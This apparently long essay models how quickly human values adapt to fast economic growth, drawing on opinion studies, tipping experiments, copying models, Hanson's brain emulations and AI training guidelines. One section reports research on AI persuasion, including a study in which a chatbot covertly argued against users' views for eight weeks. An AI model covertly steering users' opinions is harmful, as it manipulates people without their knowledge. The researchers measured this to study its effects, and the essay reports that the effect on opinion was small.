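Cohort replacement added between a quarter and half a point a year throughout. Change within cohorts was far less steady. It cancelled the effect of replacement before 1991, then reinforced it, and added about 1.3 points a year after 2002. So adults' values can change quickly, but for long periods they stay the same or move in the opposite direction.

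Support for legal marijuana also rose a great deal in these years, but Kiley and Vaisey found only weak signs that individual people were changing their minds about it, which suggests that most of the rise came from generational replacement. By contrast, all six of their questions on gay rights showed lasting individual change. The obvious difference is that gay rights received more public attention. Barack Obama and other leading Democrats endorsed same-sex marriage during the study, some leading Republicans followed, and court cases and campaigns kept the subject in the news. Personal contact seems to have mattered too. About a third of the people who told Pew they had changed their minds said it was because they knew someone gay. These explanations are tentative, since people are not always good judges of what persuaded them. Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex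 Marriage*, remark that scholars know a great deal about who supports same-sex marriage but have little evidence about what changed people's views.

Changes also last longer when something outside the person reinforces them. Private opinions had no such reinforcement, but Americans who switched party or started going to church tended to stick with it, probably because they had registered with the party or made friends at church.

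Attention is the harder limit to remove. As Kiley and Vaisey point out, only a few subjects can dominate public life at once, so in any period only a few views can change as quickly as views on same-sex marriage did. If economic change required many new values at once, they would be unlikely to all spread that quickly.

### Sudden shifts

Some customs collapse faster than any of this because people who privately dislike them follow them only because everybody else does. Once enough people break with such a custom, the rest no longer have a reason to follow it and switch quickly.

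Centola, Becker and colleagues produced such shifts on purpose in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). Ten online groups of 20 people earned money by agreeing on what to call something, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*. After each group had settled on a word, the researchers sent in people who insisted on a different one. These newcomers failed when they made up less than a quarter of the group, but could win over the rest once they reached about a quarter.

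The players had no reason to care which word won, which is rarely true of a moral question. James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler came a little closer to moral questions in a large laboratory experiment, published in 2021 and summarised in VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*. Their players lost money whenever they failed to match the others, while the researchers gradually changed which option most players preferred. A simple model, in which people switch once enough others have, correctly predicted in 96 per cent of cases whether a group would drop its old norm. Many groups never dropped it, although nearly everyone would have gained from doing so. When players could set the penalty for nonconformity, they set it too high. Helping them to see that others would also gain from a change led most groups to change.

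The end of footbinding in China is the classic historical case of rapid change. In Tinghsien, a rural district south of Beijing, families were still binding the feet of 94 per cent of girls in 1899, but by 1919 they had stopped altogether. The political scientist Gerry Mackie attributes the speed to reform societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet, so no family had to give up the custom alone.

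When a norm tips, people change what they do and what they expect of others. Their private values may have shifted over the preceding decades or not at all, and the norm's collapse only makes an existing disagreement visible. Tipping can remove the last part of a cultural lag within months or years, but it can't replace the slower changes that lead up to it.

### Could AI speed people up?

AI systems are already better than people at changing opinions in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 19,000 conversations with about 6,900 people. AI systems and human persuaders argued for British policies or asked for donations, and some conversations served as neutral comparisons. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who chose the topics, prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. AI moved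 people's agreement by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, and the debaters moved it by 8.

AI's advantage came from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect very well, and whether they were true hardly mattered. So faster persuasion would not necessarily move people towards values that suit their conditions.

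Most of the effect also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of talking to a person had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. We would expect this if people have settled views and return to them. The lasting effects of repeated conversations might add up, in which case ten conversations with AI would shift views by nearly 20 points, but nobody has shown this.

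Persuasion seems much weaker when people haven't chosen to have a debate. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One version covertly argued against the user's opinion on an economic policy, but only when the user raised the subject. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. An ordinary chatbot can't make anyone sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no sign outside experiments of the large effects that researchers measure in them.

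Opinions about a policy are weak evidence about values. Someone who opposes a carbon tax because she thinks it hurts the poor may support it, out of the same concern, once she learns that the government will pay the money back to households. Since participants in these conversations were persuaded mostly by factual claims, many may have changed their opinions in this way. Values are also tied to family, friends and habits, which a fourteen-minute conversation doesn't affect. Kiley and Vaisey detected no lasting change in how liberal or conservative the Americans over 30 in their study considered themselves, though some of them revised their views on particular policies.

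AI might ease the shortage of public attention. Television and newspapers can put only a few questions before the whole public, but an AI system could discuss a different one with each user. People would still have limited time to think about them. AI could also influence children directly, as a tutor or companion. Children raised this way might move further towards new values than children who copy their parents, but they would still need about eighteen years to grow up.

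### An estimate of the adjustment time

| Mechanism | What limits it | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic selection | Length of a generation, small differences in family size | 600 years to several thousand |
| Selection between cultures | How often groups fail or outgrow others | 200 to 1,000 years |
| Upbringing and cohort replacement | Length of adult life, copying of elders | 40 to 60 years |
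| Adults changing their minds | Settled views, scarce attention | 10 to 40 years on a prominent issue, 200 or more on most |
| Tipping | How many people are privately ready | Months to 20 years, once they are |

Genes and competition between cultures change values too slowly to matter much within a lifetime, and tipping depends on earlier changes in private values. The adjustment time therefore depends mainly on the combined effect of replacement and changed minds. Replacement alone would take about 50 years, the middle of its range. Changed minds contributed about 0.8 times as much as replacement to the fall in support for laws against interracial marriage, and about 1.6 times as much to the acceptance of same-sex relations, but they probably contribute far less on most questions. If they typically add two-thirds as much as replacement, the adjustment time is 50 ÷ (1 + ⅔), or 30 years.

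The two-thirds figure is a judgement, but past changes in opinion give a rough check on the result. The adjustment time implied by each change is the length of the period divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the starting distance to the final distance.

| Change in opinion | Assumed end point | Implied adjustment time |
|---|---|---|
| Support for laws against interracial marriage, US, 37% to 12% in 25 years | 0% | 22 years |
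| Extra support for state help in illness, East Germans, 17.8 to 9.8 points in 20 years | 0 points | 34 years |
| Disapproval of married women's paid work, US, about 80% to 20% in 53 years | 0% | 38 years |
| Less than full acceptance of same-sex relations, US, 86% to 42% in 28 years | 0% | 38 years |
| Support for same-sex marriage, US, 33% to 49% in 10 years | 70% | 18 years |

The results depend a good deal on the end points chosen. The last row uses 70 per cent because support for same-sex marriage levelled off at around that figure in Gallup's polls in the early 2020s. With universal support as the end point, the same ten years imply 37 years instead of 18. The list also over-represents fast changes, because pollsters and scholars are most interested in opinions that are moving.

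A central figure of about 30 years seems reasonable, with a range from 15 to 60. The low end assumes that children adopt new values completely and that adults change their minds as readily as they did about same-sex relations. The high end assumes that children move only halfway to the new values and that adults hardly change their minds. If AI doubled the rate at which adults change their minds and nothing else changed, the central figure would fall to about 21 years, because younger generations would still replace older ones at the same rate.

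## Can slowly changing values keep up with an economy that doubles every month?

Past changes in opinion suggest that values take about 30 years to close most of the distance to a fixed target. At that rate, they can easily keep up with an economy that doubles every 900 years. A simple model shows what happens as the doubling time shrinks to a month, though it is only an illustration because nobody has measured how far values need to move when output doubles.

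### A model of the gap

Suppose that the values with the best functional fit move one unit each time output doubles. Actual values follow them at the pace set by the adjustment time, *τ*. The gap, *G*, is how far values trail the economy, counted in doublings of output. If *T* is the doubling time in years, growth widens the gap by 1/*T* a year and adjustment narrows it by *G*/*τ*:

change in *G* per year = 1/*T* − *G*/*τ*.

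A small gap grows and a large one shrinks, until the two terms are equal. The gap then stays at

*G* = *τ*/*T*.

| Economy | Doubling time | Steady gap if *τ* is 30 years | Steady gap if *τ* is 15 to 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 909 years | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| Recent world economy | 15 years | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Industry at Hanson's full pace | 6.3 years | 4.8 | 2.4 to 9.5 |
| Yearly doubling | 1 year | 30 | 15 to 60 |
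| Monthly doubling | 1 month | 360 | 180 to 720 |

With an adjustment time of 30 years, values suit the economy of 30 years earlier once the gap between values and the economy is steady. At the recent pace of growth, that earlier economy was a quarter of the present size. Under monthly doubling, it would have been smaller than the present one by a factor of about 10^108.

If output doubled every month, the adjustment time would have to be two months to hold the gap at 2. American support for same-sex marriage, the fastest change in the earlier list of opinion shifts, had an adjustment time of 18 years, about a hundred times as long.

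### Why the gap would not reach 360

The steady gap takes decades to build up. With output doubling every month, the gap would take about 21 years to grow from 2 to 180, and by then output would have grown by a factor of around 10^74. Physical limits would stop growth long before that.

A short burst is more plausible. Suppose output doubles ten times in ten months, about as much growth as in one of Hanson's earlier modes, and then levels off at roughly a thousand times its old level. If the gap starts at *G*₀, after *t* years of growth it is

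*τ*/*T* − (*τ*/*T* − *G*₀) × e^(−*t*/*τ*).

If the gap starts at 2, after ten months it is 360 − 358 × 0.9726, or about 11.8. The values that would fit have moved ten units in that time, and actual values have moved only about 0.2.

Once growth stops, the target stops moving and values slowly approach it. With an adjustment time of 30 years, the gap falls to one doubling after 30 × ln(11.8), or about 74 years. If the gap starts at the steady level for each adjustment time, this takes about 36 years with an adjustment time of 15 years and about 158 years with one of 60.

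The same ten doublings at other speeds give these results, again with a starting gap of 2 and an adjustment time of 30 years:

| Doubling time | Time for ten doublings | Gap when growth stops | Further years until the gap is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 150 years | 2.0 | 21 |
| 6.3 years | 63 years | 4.4 | 45 |
| 1 year | 10 years | 9.9 | 69 |
| 1 month | 10 months | 11.8 | 74 |
| 1.3 weeks | 3 months | 11.9 | 74 |

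Once output doubles every year or faster, the exact speed hardly matters, because values barely change during the burst. The number of doublings matters more, since the gap can never exceed the starting gap plus that number, but it has a limited effect on how long values take to catch up. Twenty monthly doublings would leave a gap of about 21, which would take some 92 years to shrink to 1, only 18 years longer than after ten doublings.

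Values also catch up sooner when growth is fast. With monthly doubling, the gap falls to 1 about 75 years after the burst begins, compared with 171 years at the recent pace of growth, but people live with a much larger gap in the meantime. The gap added up over all the years until values fully catch up is 12 units of distance times 30 years in every row of the table. So if harm is proportional to the size of the gap, the speed of growth doesn't change the total harm, and slow growth only spreads it over more generations. Fast growth is worse if a gap of 12 does more than six times the harm of a gap of 2. That seems likely to me, because institutions can often cope with a small mismatch and fail under a large one, but nobody has evidence on gaps of that size.

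### Changing the assumptions

The model ties fitting values to total output, but they may depend on income per person instead. In the farming era, most extra output fed extra people, so fitting values may hardly have changed. In a burst of AI-driven growth, average income would rise almost as fast as output, because the human population can't double in a month. But if most of the gains went to a few owners of machines, most people's incomes would change far less than the average, and their values might not need to change as much. And if AI systems or copied minds counted as people, the population could grow along with output, and income per person might not rise.

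The values that suit an economy may also stop changing once people are rich. Inglehart's theory supports this, since people who already feel secure gain little security from more money. If they stopped changing after three more doublings, when incomes had risen eightfold, the gap would peak at about 5 and fall to 1 in about 48 years. But an economy a thousand times larger would probably also contain new things, such as artificial companions or much longer lives, that might require new values even if people were already rich.

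The values that fit an economy may instead jump when a technology arrives, as Ogburn thought the need for new accident laws followed the arrival of machines. If they stand still for five doublings and then jump five units, the average gap is the same as before. At a doubling time of 15 years, the jumps come 75 years apart, and the gap falls from about 5.4 just after one jump to 0.4 just before the next, so people's values fit almost perfectly for decades. Under monthly doubling, the jumps come every five months, and people get no such period of close fit.

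All these versions assume that growth keeps pushing values in the same direction. If each doubling were as likely to push them back as forward, ten doublings would typically move the target only about three units, and the gap at the end would be around 4 instead of 12. In the World Values Survey, countries' values moved apart over four decades in which most of those countries grew richer, which is some reason to doubt that growth pushes values in a single direction.

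The adjustment time may not be constant either. A crisis concentrates attention, so people may close a larger share of a wide gap each year than of a narrow one. If that share rises in proportion to the gap, and equals the earlier rate when the gap is 2, the ten-month burst leaves a gap of 11.3. Half of that disappears within about five years, but reaching a gap of 1 still takes about 55 years. If instead AI doubled the rate at which adults change their minds, cutting the adjustment time to 21 years, the wait would be about 52 years.

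So with most of these changes, the wait is roughly 40 to 75 years. The model also assumes that everyone thinks at the speed of a human brain and that a wide gap doesn't slow growth, and either assumption could be wrong.

### Copying elders or working things out

People may also rely less on the past when it becomes a poor guide. Anthropologists have studied this with models in which people either copy their elders or take on the extra effort or risk of working things out for themselves. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed several in the 1980s. The simplest model comes from Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, who imagined a species called the snerdwump. Some snerdwumps spend time or risk danger to find out which behaviour suits current conditions, and others copy a random member of the previous generation.

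Copying works well while it is rare, because nearly everyone worth copying has checked the facts recently. As it spreads, more snerdwumps copy others who were also copying, and the information gets older. Natural selection favours copying until it does no better than investigating. At that point the population is no fitter than if nobody copied. Later researchers call this result Rogers' paradox.

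Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, use the same logic to work out how much people should value tradition. Of two possible actions, the one that suits current conditions brings a benefit *b*, and the other brings an equal loss. People who ignore tradition give up *c* to learn which action is right, so they always end up with *b* − *c*. Traditionalists, a share *x* of the population, copy a random person from the previous generation. Between generations, a shock occurs with probability *p*, after which either action is equally likely to be the right one.

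Every copied action goes back to somebody who worked it out. The chance that this happened one generation ago is 1 − *x*, the chance that it happened two generations ago is *x*(1 − *x*), and so on. The action is still reliable if there has been no shock since, which has a chance of 1 − *p* over one generation and (1 − *p*)² over two. After a shock it is right only half the time, so on average it brings nothing. Adding up all the possibilities, a traditionalist can expect

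*b*(1 − *x*)(1 − *p*) / (1 − *x*(1 − *p*)).

In equilibrium this equals *b* − *c*, which gives the share of traditionalists:

*x* = (*c* − *pb*) / (*c*(1 − *p*)).

The share falls as shocks become more likely, and it reaches zero when *p* equals *c*/*b*. Beyond that point, following tradition isn't worthwhile even for someone who copies a person who has just worked out the answer.

To connect this to growth using invented figures, suppose that working things out uses up half of what it gains, and that each doubling of output has a one in ten chance of causing a shock.

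| Economy | Doublings per generation | Chance of a shock per generation | Share who follow tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 0.03 | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| Recent world economy | 1.7 | 16% | 81% |
| Industry at Hanson's full pace | 4 | 34% | 48% |
| Yearly doubling | 25 | 93% | 0% |
| Monthly doubling | 300 | almost 100% | 0% |

With these figures, tradition disappears once the economy doubles in less than about 3.8 years. Other figures would change that threshold, but monthly doubling would still be far too fast for tradition to survive unless shocks were very rare.

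### Would a society without tradition be in equilibrium?

In Giuliano and Nunn's model, once tradition has disappeared it would not come back, because anyone who started copying the previous generation would do worse than the rest. People's way of choosing has then settled, but what they choose still changes with every other shock on average. Their values may therefore have functional fit without ever being settled.

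Even that fit depends on the model's assumption that people choose once, for life, which fails under monthly doubling. If each monthly doubling has a one in ten chance of causing a shock, an answer stays reliable for about ten months, or roughly 3 per cent of a 25-year generation. Working it out once would no longer be worth the effort, and people would have to do it again some 30 times in a generation. If that takes more effort than it is worth, the result reverses and, as Giuliano and Nunn note, everybody copies. Nobody is then checking, so the traditions they copy have no connection with current conditions. Very fast change could therefore leave a society with no tradition or with only stale tradition, depending on how easily people can find things out.

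AI might make finding out easier, but only if it learns from the world and not just from people. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, simulated 1,000 people who could investigate for themselves, copy one another, or copy an AI system that had learned from the whole population. Copying the AI carried no penalty, yet in the long run the population was no better adapted than one in which everyone investigated alone. Fewer people investigated when they could copy the AI, and the AI's knowledge came from those who did. An AI system that investigated for itself would lower *c*, which would leave everyone better off in the model and weaken tradition further.

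A society where nobody learned from the past would also lose knowledge that no single person could rediscover. Boyd and Richerson (1996) point out that rats can pick up a taste for a food from other rats, but each could have learned that habit alone, whereas human culture accumulates. In much of Latin America, cooks traditionally boil maize with limestone or ash, which prevents pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of niacin. They did this long before anyone knew why it worked, and someone who demanded a reason would probably have dropped the custom and become ill. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) therefore treats learning from others as essential to human adaptation.

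In Rogers's model, as he acknowledged, individuals never improve on what they copy, so inherited knowledge can only decay. *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning* (Turner, Moya and colleagues, 2023) relaxes that assumption. Its simulated learners start from what a successful member of the previous generation knew and then test it by trial and error. Copying still becomes less common as change becomes more frequent, but when there are many possible behaviours, it can be advantageous even if the best one changes in more than half of all generations. An outdated tradition does more harm when there are only two options, because it points to the only wrong one, than when there are ten and people can still try the other nine. So tradition disappears completely in Rogers's model partly because the model allows only two options and individuals who investigate always find the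 right one.

People can also copy someone other than their elders. In the simulations of *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, frequent change favours copying the young, unless it is so frequent that most individuals do better on their own. But after a sudden change, there may be nobody of any age worth copying. In the experiment in *Dynamic social learning in temporally and spatially variable environments*, 53 per cent of group members were choosing the best option in the first rounds after a participant moved to a new group, compared with only 31 per cent after conditions changed for everybody at once. Participants also relied less on copying in the second case. A burst of economic growth would be more like that case, because it would leave no established locals to learn from, as immigrants have.

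Rogers's model is harder to apply to values because he assumed that the benefit of a behaviour doesn't depend on how many others adopt it. He thought this might hold for farming or hunting techniques but not for most social behaviour, for which he warned that his model was probably a poor guide. Someone who works out alone that a new rule about property or marriage would suit the economy better gains little until other people accept it. People also use their values to decide what counts as a benefit. The copying models are therefore better at showing when people would stop trusting inherited advice than what they would come to value instead.

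### The evidence from climate

Two experiments described in a working paper by Giuliano and Nunn (2017) give some support to the prediction that instability weakens tradition. In one, a few dozen students played farmers choosing between two crops over 20 seasons. In the other, 62 undergraduates looked for a reward in a virtual maze. Both groups relied less on other people's choices when conditions were less stable. However, the experiments tested how people learn from others in a game, and the players had no inherited customs to give up.

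Giuliano and Nunn tested the idea on real traditions using climate data for the years 500 to 1900. They chose climate because it affected how people should live, but people had hardly any effect on it in those centuries. They took temperatures that climate scientists had reconstructed from tree rings, ice cores and similar evidence, divided the period into 70 generations of 20 years, and calculated how much the average temperature varied from one generation to the next in each part of the world. They then matched these figures to the places where people's ancestors had lived.

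Across 75 countries, people whose ancestors had a less stable climate said that tradition mattered less to them. The difference was modest, at about 0.2 points on a six-point scale for each standard deviation of instability. Customs on cousin marriage, polygamy and women's work had also persisted less in countries where ancestral climates had varied more. The same was true of marriage within one's own group among children of immigrants to the United States, and of traditional languages among Native Americans.

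Part of this evidence is now in dispute. In a replication, Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026) found several major inconsistencies between the article's descriptions of its methods and its computer code. They describe the link between climate and tradition as "more nuanced" once the code matches the text. In a draft, Bertoli and colleagues (2024) counted 26 coding mistakes and could correct 14. After the corrections, 9 of the 17 main estimates they checked were statistically indistinguishable from zero. One mistake was using answers about language from the 1930 census, which had not asked the necessary questions. Another was counting children under five as not speaking their ancestral language, although the later censuses had not asked about them.

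Giuliano and Nunn (2024) reply in *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"* that their tables are correct and that their conclusions survive the alternative samples. They object most strongly to a correction that drops everyone living outside a metropolitan area. In the replication's own corrected tables for Native Americans, the link between climate and language stays strong if rural people remain in the sample. Leaving them out removes about three-quarters of the original observations, and the link is no longer significant. I think Giuliano and Nunn are right about rural residents, since many Native Americans live outside cities, but the results for immigrants' languages look fragile. The replication checked only the analyses of individuals, so it doesn't affect the comparison between countries.

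Even if every result held, these climates changed very little compared with an economy that doubles every month. A generation's average temperature typically differed from the long-run average by about a quarter of a degree Celsius. At most, the study shows that people who lived with moderate instability became somewhat less attached to their traditions. It doesn't test what happens when conditions change hundreds of times in a generation.

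### A speed limit from biology

Biologists have studied a version of the gap model in which falling too far behind is fatal. In 1995 Reinhard Bürger and Michael Lynch considered a population in which the best value of an inherited trait, such as body size, keeps shifting in one direction. Natural selection moves the population in the same direction, but the population always lags behind. *Predicting patterns of long-term adaptation and extinction with population genetics* (2016) explains that if the best value shifts faster than a critical speed, the population lags so far behind that deaths outnumber births, and it shrinks towards extinction.

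The logic carries over to the gap formula. If a society can function only while its gap is below some maximum, the fastest growth it can sustain has a doubling time of

*τ* / largest bearable gap.

With an adjustment time of 30 years, a society that can tolerate a gap of 5 can keep up with an economy that doubles every six years. One that can tolerate a gap of 30 can keep up with yearly doubling. Nobody knows the largest gap a society can tolerate. Under the model, we can infer from the modern world only that it is above 2.

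Biological populations can keep up with a changing environment only if it changes slowly. Bürger and Lynch put the limit at about a tenth of a standard deviation of the trait per generation, and thought it might be as low as a hundredth. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, simulated 120,000 populations with characteristics typical of wild species. Only about 5 per cent kept up indefinitely, and the team concluded that most species can sustain no more than 2 to 4 per cent of a standard deviation per generation. They also warn that a population changing at a steady pace may look as if it is keeping up while it falls further behind, until it abruptly collapses. Similarly, rapid change in people's answers to surveys of values would not show that their values were keeping up with the economy.

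The comparison fails in an important way because a changing climate makes life harder for a species that lags behind, while growth makes a society richer. A rich society can support many people whose values don't suit it, so the bearable gap may grow with the economy. But a richer society may also have more powerful weapons and more ways to do damage with outdated rules.

A critical speed also matters only if fast growth lasts. Half of the populations that Pagel and colleagues simulated survived for more than 141 generations, although nearly all were eventually doomed. Ten monthly doublings would take a thirtieth of one human generation. The danger would come afterwards, while the gap of nearly 12 slowly closed. The gap would still be above 4 after 30 years and would take about 53 years to return to its starting value of 2.

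## Would minds that run faster than human brains keep up?

So far, everyone in the gap model has thought at the speed of a human brain. In his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson instead describes an economy where most workers are ems, short for brain emulations. To make one, engineers would scan a particular person's brain in fine detail and build a computer model that processes signals in the same way. The em would have that person's memories, skills and temperament, but on fast enough hardware it would think much faster. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and Hanson guesses that the first ems will arrive within roughly a century. His scenario is still the strongest case anyone has made that values could keep up with an economy that doubles every month.

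### A doubling every 83 years

Hanson thinks a typical em would run at about a thousand times human speed, in an economy that doubles roughly monthly. In one calendar month such an em lives through 1,000 months, or about 83 years. If its values take 30 years of its own experience to adjust, as people's do, the steady gap is 30 ÷ 83, or about 0.4 doublings. The gap for people today is about 2 doublings.

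| Speed relative to a human brain | Experienced time per monthly doubling | Steady gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month | 360 |
| 100 | 8.3 years | 3.6 |
| 180 | 15 years | 2 |
| 1,000 | 83 years | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 830 years | 0.04 |

Any em faster than about 180 times human speed would therefore have a smaller gap than people have now. Hanson expects typical ems to find their world more stable than ours and to need little retraining during a career of a century. The growth rates support this, since output would grow about 2.3-fold in those hundred experienced years, compared with about sixfold in a 40-year human career at the recent pace. Even if the economy doubled every 1.3 weeks, the fastest case in Hanson's growth estimates, a typical em would experience 25 years per doubling and have a gap of 1.2.

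The gap might be smaller still. Most growth in this economy comes from making more ems, and competition between them keeps wages close to what it costs to run one. If the values that fit an economy depend on income per person, they would hardly change after the first ems had settled in, just as they may hardly have changed in the farming era.

Hanson says that the era might last only a year or two of calendar time but seem like several millennia to typical ems. At a thousand times human speed, a year or two would seem like one or two millennia, so several millennia would require faster ems or a longer era. The difference hardly affects his argument, because a single calendar year contains 33 adjustment times. The next era is a bigger worry, because Hanson speculates that its economy might double within hours. If output doubled every ten hours, an em at the same speed would experience little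 more than a year per doubling, and its gap would grow towards 26 doublings unless minds sped up again.

### Would human minds accept life as an em?

The first ems would start with human values, but Hanson expects them to do some things that would horrify most people. Many would split off a copy to do a few hours' work and then end the copy. Hanson thinks they would see this as choosing not to remember an afternoon.

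In a *Guardian* review, Steven Poole objected that anyone told that someone will scan their mind and then destroy their body will take this as a threat of murder. The first ems would have the same minds as people, so they might react the same way, in which case much of the scenario would never happen.

Hanson, in *How Culturally Plastic?*, answers Poole and other critics with examples from history. Foragers would have doubted that anyone could live like farmers, and a farmer of a thousand years ago would have doubted that people would spend fifteen years in school and then work in large organisations with many explicit rules and ranks. Both changes happened, the second within a few centuries. Typical ems would experience thousands of years, which he thinks is plenty of time to adapt. He adds that anthropologists, who study how much culture can change, tend to think it can change a great deal.

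The gap model supports his view, if ems can function while they adjust. If the move to em life immediately opened a gap of 12, about as wide as a ten-month burst would leave among people, ems running at a thousand times human speed would narrow it to 1 in 87 experienced years, or 32 calendar days. Narrowing a gap of 100 to 1 would take 151 experienced years, or 55 calendar days.

Past cultural changes suggest that ems might have time for some adjustments but not others. The changes in values that followed industry took roughly 50 to 150 years, which a typical em would live through in 18 to 55 calendar days. Lasting inequality came four millennia after farming, which would be four calendar years for ems, and the em era would end before then. Slow economic change probably explains most of that delay, however. Hanson believes that ten thousand years was too short for people to adapt fully to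 farming. If so, the one or two thousand years that ems would experience look short too.

He can partly reconcile the two claims, because a society can function while its members suppress older inclinations. In *Forage vs Farm Future*, he guesses that ems would reuse farmers' ways of doing this. Ems might adopt farmers' stoicism, self-sacrifice and self-control without their love of land or insistence on monogamy, and religious ems might more readily accept deletion when a better version replaced them. A reader replied that religious people are less resigned to death than is commonly thought, and that religious ems might fear damnation. An em that obeys a norm through fear or discipline has changed its behaviour more than its values.

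### Old minds and new copies

The 30-year figure assumes that generations replace each other at the human pace, but ems need not die of old age. Hanson thinks they would do their best work at a subjective age of anywhere from 50 to a few hundred years, and could then retire to a slower speed instead of ending. He also expects their minds to grow less flexible with experience.

Among people, generational replacement alone would take about 50 years, and adults who change their minds speed this up by about two-thirds. If adult lives were five times as long, replacement alone would take about 250 years.

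| Ems' adult lives and flexibility | Adjustment time, in experienced years | Steady gap |
|---|---|---|
| As long and as flexible as people's | 30 | 0.4 |
| Five times as long, equally flexible | 58 | 0.7 |
| Five times as long, adults never change their minds | 250 | 3 |

So long lives alone don't overturn Hanson's result, but ems with both long lives and rigid minds would have a wider gap than people have today. The gap would match today's if ems took about 167 experienced years to adjust.

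Employers could get round this by making new workers. A young em could go through childhood and training in about 20 experienced years, or one calendar week, and its employer could then make any number of copies. Hanson expects strong competition to leave most ems as copies of the thousand or so people best suited to em work. Selection among copies doesn't have to wait for births and deaths, so it could change the workforce in weeks, while the same change through selection among humans takes centuries. If ems with a helpful attitude began as 1 per cent of the workforce and doubled relative to the rest every ten experienced years, they would make up half of it after 66 experienced years, or 24 days.

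Selection of this kind has limits. Copies of the same thousand people are much alike, so if conditions changed in a way that suited none of them, there would be little variety to choose from. Established ems could also use their money, allies and long experience of em politics to protect their positions, and those in charge might prefer a copy of themselves to a younger rival with different views. Hanson assumes that competition would end such habits, but a few firms or clans of copies with secure control of the market could keep them up for a long time.

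### Ten speeds, ten histories

Hanson imagines ems running at anywhere from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed, grouped into speed classes. Bosses and software engineers would run faster than other workers, and faster ems would have higher status. He expects the classes to develop different cultures.

Values that the economy holds in place would differ little between fast classes, since the steady gap is tiny at both 1,000 and 10,000 times human speed. Other values could drift apart, because the faster ems would live through about 830 years each month while the slower ones lived through 83. Conversation would do little to keep those values similar, because the faster ems would wait a long time for replies. If a typical em took a minute to answer a question, a boss ten times as fast would experience a ten-minute wait. A typical em that asked a person the same question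 would wait nearly 17 hours.

A human parliament that took six months to pass a bill would keep typical ems waiting 500 subjective years, so the ems would either live under very old laws or write their own. Hanson doubts that one vote per em would work when ems run at such different speeds, and suggests weighting votes by speed. That would give little say to slow retirees, the ems most likely to hold older values.

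### Humans would get a year or two

Hanson concedes in *How Culturally Plastic?* that humans may experience only a few years of the em era and the transition before it, while ems experience millennia. How far human behaviour would adapt is therefore, he writes, "more of an open question".

In the gap model, people almost certainly fall behind. If the era lasts two years, output doubles 24 times. People who start with a gap of 2 end with a gap of about 25, while their own values move by less than one unit.

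People might not need to change their values further. In Hanson's scenario, most people live far from the em cities and retire comfortably on their investments in the em economy. Their values needn't suit the life of a worker who is one of a million copies. Peter McCluskey, another critic whom Hanson quotes, points out that farmers came to outnumber foragers without meddling much in how foragers governed themselves. Hanson largely accepts this, but he also holds that whenever an older way of life conflicted with the new economy's needs, the new economy won. People could therefore keep their values as long as ems, even with a thousand years or more to reconsider, had no pressing reason to object and kept respecting people's property.

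### AI systems change by replacement

Today's AI systems think fast, but their values don't change as an em's would. An em learns from what happens to it, as a person does. An AI company shapes a model's values in training, using huge amounts of text, people's ratings of its answers and, increasingly, written guidelines. After release, the company mostly leaves those values alone until the next version. A model can hold a million conversations in a day and finish with the same values, so its speed gives it no equivalent of the em's 83 years.

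AI models are replaced very quickly. One website that recorded its users' chats went through three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and three of GPT-4 in about a year. Each switch replaced every copy on the site at once, as if a whole generation had retired overnight. However, people who download a model can keep running the old version for as long as they like.

Developers can also reverse a value by rewriting a document. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its models. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways that people can understand, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure even if they complete the task. The two best-known documents of this kind disagree on whether AI might deserve moral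 consideration. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models calls the question deeply uncertain, while Microsoft asserts that its AI is not conscious and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights. Two companies created this difference by writing documents, whereas among people it might take generations to develop.

Writing the documents is the slow part. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that Microsoft's 37-page code is meant to guide models in 2027 and beyond. Microsoft spent five to six months on the draft, consulted experts, and then asked for public comments over six weeks. It left some questions open, such as how AI should treat someone in a sensitive state. In an economy that doubled every month, output would grow about a hundredfold between the start of drafting and the end of the comment period.

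Suppose a company took seven months to prepare each set of guidelines, then used the resulting model for six months. Even if the guidelines suited the economy perfectly when work on them began, the model's values would be seven doublings out of date at its release and thirteen when its successor arrived, or ten on average. During a ten-month burst, this is hardly better than people would do. Afterwards, the next model could close the whole gap in about a year, while people would need about 74 years to reduce theirs to one doubling. A company could also let AI systems write the guidelines in a day, but then people would no longer be deciding the new values.

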